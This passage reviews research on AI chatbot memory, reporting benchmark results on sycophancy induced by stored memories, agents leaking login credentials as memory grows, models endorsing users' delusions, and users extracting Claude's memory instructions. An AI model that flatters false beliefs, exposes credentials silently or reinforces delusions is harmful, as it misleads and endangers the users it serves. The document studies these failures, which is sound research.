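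*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Claude models on harder cases. Each of its 500 cases had a question and a list of invented memories, which the researchers put into the model's input at the start of the chat, much as Claude's software does. In 200 cases, the memories included a belief or self-image that should not have affected the answer. In another 200, they included irrelevant facts from a different part of the person's life. In the remaining 100, the model needed the memories to answer well. The table shows how often models failed.

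| Model | Sycophantic answer | Irrelevant memory affected answer | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, so the figures in the first column don't estimate how often Claude fails in ordinary use. For the first two columns, they also ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was bad. The comparison between models is more useful. Both Claude models did better than the median in every column, and Opus 4.5 was the best of all 18 at using helpful memories. GPT-5.2 resisted bad memories better but ignored more of the helpful ones.

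Filtering doesn't easily avoid this trade-off. When the researchers let through only memories that closely matched the question, the average rate of sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which the models failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

Neither study explains how a mistaken belief gets from one chat into the next. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Recalling Too Well*. They simulated short conversations in which a user held a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly with no context switched to the answer the misconception favored.

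Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when it had the conversation and 40.2% of the time when it had notes from Mem0, one of the three memory systems tested. With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 switched on 41.2% of moral questions but only 3.5% of scientific and medical ones.

The researchers mostly blame the note-taking. The systems saved short snippets of what the user had said and tended to lose the assistant's correction. On the moral questions, the rate with Mem0 was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). Zep, another of the systems, seems to have kept more of what the assistant said, and with Zep a challenge cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, but the landlord in our example moved on without accepting it.

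These results complicate Willison's relief that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations left out the model's replies, because leaving them out removes the model's corrections as well as its mistakes.

Claude may do better than Mem0 here. It writes memory topics during the chat, when its own replies are still in its input, so it can save the objection along with the claim. But the topics are short, and caveats are easy to cut. Bensal and colleagues found that also giving the memory system the assistant's replies reduced sycophancy, so Anthropic could check this fairly easily if it hasn't already.

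*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did not test Claude but found similar results with seven memory systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, answered 74% of the factual questions correctly without a memory system and 56% to 63% with one. When the researchers examined three of the systems more closely, using a smaller model, they found that in about 60% of errors the system had retrieved the relevant memory but the model used it badly. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made its performance worse on average.

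### When Claude acts on its memories

A user who reads a sycophantic answer may notice the sycophancy, but in Cowork, Claude uses the same memory with less supervision.

*Remembering More, Risking More*, by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, tested whether agents become less safe as they accumulate ordinary, harmless memories. The study used two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SeClaw, whose agents keep their memories in plain text files and can work with the files and accounts on a user's computer. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

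In a typical case, an agent writes a script to check that a system is running properly and saves a note on how to use the script. In a later session, the user asks for the check, and the agent follows its note and exposes login credentials. The researchers ran 20 such tasks while padding the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of routine, unrelated work.

Agents leaked credentials more often as the memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. The increase was steepest for Haiku and smallest for Opus, and no agent pointed out the problem. With 20 tasks, one extra leak changes the rate by five percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The increase across all seven combinations is harder to attribute to chance.

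The researchers think that safety instructions have less effect when a model has more text to process, and that a lot of routine technical material makes handling credentials look normal. It is uncertain how far this applies to Cowork. Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers when it uses memory, and Claude's memory has its own rules on what to store.

The same researchers also tested office assistants, whose failures are more like those a consultant or manager might encounter. In one example, a memory system combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. In another, an assistant at a medical practice used one patient's records in a reply to someone else.

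Systems that drew only on recent material stayed fairly safe. Rates of unsafe replies rose most in systems that searched widely through old material, and those that often relied on summaries also tended to do worse. Anthropic replaced the single summary with separate entries, which may reduce the kind of blending that produced the £20,000. But it also let Claude use project memory in ordinary chats, which gives it more old material to misapply.

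### Delusions and long conversations

The most serious worry about chatbots with memory is that they could help someone build up a delusion. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) argue that continuity is central to the cases reported so far. Conversations that once started afresh each time can now continue for weeks or months, with the chatbot returning to the same themes. The researchers think these delusions could not have taken their present form without this continuity.

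The figures behind this concern are rough. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a study that found comparable rates of severe cases for Claude. Some of these people would have had delusions anyway, but nobody has worked out how many.

Their own experiment used long conversations but no stored memory. A researcher held a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe he is living in a computer simulation. The team then sent test messages from Lee to five models after showing them none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it.

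GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the conversation went on. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did well and intervened more firmly as it continued. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes one answer in which Claude urged Lee to step away from the mirror and call someone.

This is good news about long chats, but weaker evidence about memory. Claude had all 116 turns and could work out how Lee had got into this state. In a new chat, it might have only a note that he is interested in simulation theory and keeps a log of evidence, which sounds like a hobby. In Jain and Bensal's experiments, Claude models did far better with whole conversations than with condensed versions. I wouldn't assume that Claude would be as firm with Lee if it had only a condensed version, though Nicholls's team didn't test this.

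*DelusionEval* (2026) used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed a delusion 12.3% of the time, compared with 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.3% for Grok 4.20. Longer histories generally made the models behave worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history. So more context doesn't reliably help either, although it did help Claude with Lee.

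### The instructions that came with memory

In October 2025, users extracted the instructions that Claude received along with its memories. One set of rules required Claude to bring up a memory only when it was relevant, and to do so as if it just knew the fact. Claude also had to match its explanations to the user's expertise and ignore sensitive details unless the user asked for them or a safe answer depended on them.

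Another set discouraged closeness. Claude was to avoid implying familiarity, keep a professional emotional distance and watch for signs that a user was becoming dependent. One listed sign was a user saying that talking to Claude helps.

One critic that month liked the rules on using memories but thought the rules on closeness would do real damage. In the critic's view, people who say that talking helps are mostly fine, and a suddenly colder Claude may be the worst thing for someone who is struggling. The critic also thought the danger was small, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already one of the least sycophantic models and Anthropic limited the length of chats.

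The critic suggested using a separate program to pick out the few worrying conversations, as Anthropic already did for biological risks, and leaving the rest alone. Claude could also disregard any stored preference that seemed bad for the user. The critic conceded that people inside Anthropic might know of problems that outsiders couldn't see.

There is a reasonable case for the rules. Some users had grown unhealthily attached to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that also had memory, and Anthropic presumably wanted to avoid a repeat. Luke Nicholls told 404 Media that the more people like a model and think of it as an entity, the more they may trust it when it reinforces false ideas about reality. He expected design choices that increase intimacy to raise that risk. Memory is probably one such choice, because a chatbot that asks how your sister's wedding went feels more like a friend.

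The later experiments suggest that the critic relied too much on Claude's low sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-lowest sycophancy rate of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested without context, but adding a memory profile raised that rate by 33 points.

But keeping an emotional distance wouldn't fix the failures in these experiments. Claude can be professional with the landlord and still put the repainting charge in his letter. Pulipaka and colleagues compared instructions on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instruction with the best balance required models to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs or preferences as fact. Claude's rules already covered relevance, and a rule about beliefs would directly address the landlord's problem.

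A warning about memory use would need careful wording. Xiang and colleagues tried a general warning to use memory only when appropriate. It helped when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but it made answers worse when the user wanted a personal recommendation.
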